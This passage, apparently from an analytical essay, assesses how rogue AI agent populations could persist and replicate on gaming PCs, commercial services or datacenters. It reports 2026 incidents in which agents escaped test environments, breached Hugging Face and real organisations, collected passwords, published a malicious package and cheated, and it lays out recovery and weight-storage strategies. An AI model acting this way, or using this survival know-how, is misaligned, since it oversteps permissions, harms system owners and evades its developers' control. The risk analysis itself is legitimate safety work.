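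A mixed population is only as hard to cut off as its strong machines, but those can be gaming PCs instead of datacenter machines. At 40 tokens per second, one gaming PC generates as much text as about 1,500 TV boxes that share a model in groups of 15. A population with a few hundred gaming PCs could run its model on them and use the weak devices to relay messages and look for new machines. It would be nearly as hard to cut off as a home population, and it would make far better use of the weak devices than if it split a model between them.

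### Recovering from losses

The text files that define an agent take up about 50 kilobytes, roughly 270,000 times less than a 27B model at 4 bits. Even a slow home connection can send them in less than a tenth of a second. One surviving agent on a commercial AI service could restore a thousand copies in minutes if it had enough accounts and money. Agents can also edit these files, and versions that spread better would become more common over time.

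But if every supplier refused to serve them, all the copies would stop at once, except those on machines able to run an open-weight model. Those copies could switch to that model. The ability to run on consumer hardware therefore also helps a population that normally uses something better.

A datacenter population that lost its server would have to find another $14,400 a month or break into another guarded machine. A home population could regrow from a single copy if R was still above 1, though at one doubling every 11 days it would need nearly four months to reach a thousand copies.

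### Would a capable model choose home computers?

A capable rogue model might prefer datacenter chips and use home computers only as a refuge. That preference makes financial sense only for a population of about 50 agents or more, because a smaller one would leave much of a server idle and pay more per agent than it would for gaming cards. In its 2024 analysis of rogue replication, METR imagined rogue AIs running on hidden clusters of chips, not household PCs.

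Consumer machines are harder to use as a refuge. Jeff Watkins of NorthStar Intelligence told Live Science that a model as powerful as Anthropic's Mythos could not currently replicate itself because it needs too many resources. Such a model could not run on a gaming PC either. It would have to install a smaller model there instead, as the Claude agents did with Qwen in Palisade's tests. The smaller model would have the larger one's notes but not its abilities, and it might not have the same goals.

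The small model would then have to get the population back into a datacenter by earning money, passing identity checks or breaking into well-guarded servers, which are the jobs small models do worst. It would have a better chance if the larger model had left it funds and instructions.

Home computers could also store a large model without running it. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash takes up 374 GB at 4 bits, so it could be split across 38 PCs with 10 GB of free disk space each. This would matter mainly for a stolen closed model because, unlike an open-weight model, it has no public copy to download again.

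So the claim is probably right about a model that can already support itself in datacenters, but no known model has done that. For a small open-weight model released today, home computers would be the only machines it had much chance of keeping, rather than a place to retreat to.

### Would criminals just get a better worm?

Many security specialists think small models will mainly improve criminals' tools. Antoine Casanova-Mazet of HIM Business School described Palisade's system to Live Science as "a worm with a planner attached". Watkins considered it less urgent for now than ransomware, stolen passwords and other familiar attacks. Live Science also mentions a 2025 study in which researchers argued that the ability to copy itself does not make an agent dangerous, and that its goals, persistence and access to tools matter more.

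A criminal can supply all of those. Criminals already know how to break into machines and collect money, so in the near term a small model would probably do more harm in their hands than on its own.

Botnet owners also have good reasons not to create a rogue population. A population that nobody directs earns them nothing. It would be simpler to run the model on their own server and have the infected machines send requests to it. That works with weak devices, avoids installing a model thousands of times and keeps the owner in charge.

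Police can seize the server, and each seizure gives criminals a reason to put the model on the infected machines instead, much as the operators of GameOver Zeus had infected PCs pass instructions to one another. A worm that ran its model on infected machines could continue after its owners went to prison, as PlugX did after its operators abandoned it. A criminal's worm is therefore a likely origin for a rogue population rather than an alternative to one.

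### What happened outside laboratories in 2026?

AI agents got into real computer systems without permission several times in 2026. The largest case was the breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives a timeline. On 12 May, during a training run, an agent left a note on an internal OpenAI server asking other agents for a missing file. Over the following weeks, agents turned the server into a message board and found ways to reach the internet. Some OpenAI staff noticed in late May, but the people who handled a security incident on the server in early July did not know how significant it was.

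OpenAI rebuilt the server, which erased the message board, but agents had set up a new one by 8 July. They then broke into Hugging Face, which disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI's own alarm went off three days later, and the company began stopping the evaluation runs. By then the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026).

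Of the four arrangements, this episode most resembled a population running on a commercial AI service. The agents quickly recovered from the loss of their message board, but OpenAI ran their models and could end the episode by stopping the runs. Relying too much on that kind of control is still risky, since more than two months passed between the first note and the alarm.

The agents were looking for ways to pass a cybersecurity test, not trying to survive, and 93% of the tasks they discussed during the breach came from a set that no OpenAI model had ever solved. But without being told to, some of them stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting passwords and access for the group. That is closer to how a rogue population would have to behave.

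Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs for similar behaviour. Its report, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), describes six of them. Claude models were instructed to break into fictional companies and told they had no internet access. Because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner, the models did have access, and they broke into the systems of three real organisations using basic methods, such as exploiting weak passwords.

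Anthropic managed to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. This partly answers the complaint that Palisade's and Toronto's targets had unrealistically weak defences, since some real targets have weak defences too.

In one incident, the model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one. This is one of the few real-world figures for how many machines an agent has to scan to break into one, though a single case can't establish a rate, and the model stopped once it concluded that the target was real. A population on home machines would also need the target to have a good graphics card. If the same rate held and one in ten vulnerable machines had such a card, a copy would have to scan about 90,000 machines to find one it could run on, 90 times as many as in the earlier example, where one machine in a thousand was suitable.

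In another incident, Claude Mythos 5 needed a phone number to open an email account. It tried several ways to get money for one, and all of them failed, but it then found a free email provider that let it sign up without a number. It used the address to publish a malicious software package, which 15 real systems ran in the hour or so before the site's security software removed it. Since a frontier model struggled to raise the price of a phone number, a small model would probably find it even harder to pay a monthly rent.

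There were smaller incidents too. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) recounts how an unreleased OpenAI model escaped its test environment and posted on GitHub, a site for sharing code. Another group of OpenAI's agents took over a page on a German wiki, which the company failed to disclose, according to Fortune (2026). In a December 2025 study described by Live Science, researchers linked to Alibaba reported that an experimental agent had left its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. METR has documented 44 cases in which agents acted against their users' intentions, broke out of test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*.

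As of early December 2026, nobody has publicly reported a rogue population that sustained itself. The models in the Hugging Face and Anthropic incidents could break into systems, coordinate and open accounts, but their developers supplied the inference throughout. Anthropic found no case where Claude copied itself out or pursued a goal of its own.

The lack of reports is good evidence against a large population that spreads by breaking into machines, because such a population would probably have contacted researchers' decoy computers by now. It is weaker evidence against a few hundred copies on the PCs of willing hosts or a small number of agents that buy inference through ordinary accounts.

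### The forecast of 100,000 rogue agents

In a 2025 variation on *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress, about 100,000 rogue instances are running by November 2026, but no real ones are publicly known.

The forecast assumed a population could get very large resources. At $290 a month each, 100,000 gaming cards would cost about $350 million a year. That is 12% of the 2023 losses from business email compromise, so a population would need to be one of the world's most successful fraudsters to pay for them. If it instead used hijacked gaming PCs, each for three hours a day, it would need 800,000 of them, about 60 times the middle estimate of how many it could capture.

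However, the missed date is stronger evidence about when such a population might appear than about whether it could. A population that started with one copy on 1 January 2027 and doubled every 11 days would reach 100,000 in early July if it didn't run out of machines first, so a forecast can look completely wrong just half a year before it comes true.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet in six to twelve months. He also described a botnet of AI agents that could do billions of dollars of damage (Ortutay, 2026, *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*). The damage figure is easier to believe than the takeover, because NotPetya did that much damage in 2017 without any AI.

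The computer scientist Vishal Misra told Ortutay that the agents in the summer's incidents "did exactly what they were trained to do" and that the security of their test environments was extremely lax. OpenAI's investigation supports much of this. It found that training had rewarded increasingly elaborate cheating, which may have made the agents more likely to cheat in the cybersecurity test. But even without goals of its own, a population could be hard to stop if training left its agents very persistent and good at getting around obstacles, and they were given a badly chosen task.

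Amodei's warning was about frontier-level agents, and the summer's incidents involved models far too large for home computers. OpenAI expects many other models, including open-source ones, to reach comparable abilities soon. Most of those will need datacenter chips at first, so a rogue population could become possible in datacenters before one with the same skills could run on home computers.

### How AI companies rank the threat

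The leading AI companies give autonomous replication less weight than biological weapons, cyberattacks or AI that speeds up AI research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires stronger safeguards when a model reaches a danger threshold in a "Tracked Category". OpenAI instead made autonomous replication a "Research Category", a subject for further study, saying that its account of how replication would cause harm was not yet mature enough.

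OpenAI tracks a risk only if the harm is plausible, measurable, severe, impossible with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars.

Several of OpenAI's criteria for tracking a risk are easier to meet now than in April 2025. Palisade and the Toronto team have since measured replication in a single run, from break-in to working copy, and a population on neglected home computers might well be impossible to remove completely. But although a home population is the hardest kind to shut down, it is also one of the hardest to justify tracking under these criteria, because it would probably fail the severity test. A few thousand slow agents could persist for years without causing anything close to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

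OpenAI counts replication separately only when the harm does not also depend on abilities in its tracked categories, so a population that spread by breaking into computers would partly fall under cybersecurity, where the rules are strict. If a model reaches the "critical" level, OpenAI is supposed to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. After the Hugging Face breach, experts said that the models involved may already have reached a level that called for a temporary halt, as Nolan reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (2026). In September, OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, the first model that it rated critical for cyber risk, according to Fortune.

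OpenAI also assesses the risk of "loss of control". Its *Frontier Governance Framework* defines this as the inability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, or independent conduct by a model that would be a crime, such as theft or extortion, if a person did it. An OpenAI model that ran on stolen computers would fit both parts of this definition.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required stronger safeguards for models that crossed thresholds related to weapons of mass destruction or automated AI research. Anthropic mentioned replication only as an example of other abilities that might deserve similar attention. It planned to watch instead for a general warning sign, the ability to do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Anthropic chose its priorities after consulting outside experts and forecasters and commissioning research.

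Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 around regular reports on the risks of all its deployed models. The threshold changes it has announced since then again concern weapons and AI research (Anthropic, 2026).

There is a reasonable case for ranking replication below these other dangers. An agent that can replicate still needs a way to do serious harm, and the companies test directly for the most serious ways. A frontier model is also hard to run outside a datacenter, so its developer can concentrate on guarding the weights. Anthropic aimed to have a model's weights well protected against theft by criminals and other non-state attackers when the model reached the two-to-eight-hour level.

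That reasoning doesn't apply to small open-weight models, which anyone can already download without having to steal them. The best models that fit on a gaming card have time horizons of perhaps three to eight hours, around the level that Anthropic treated in 2025 as an early sign that replication might need attention.
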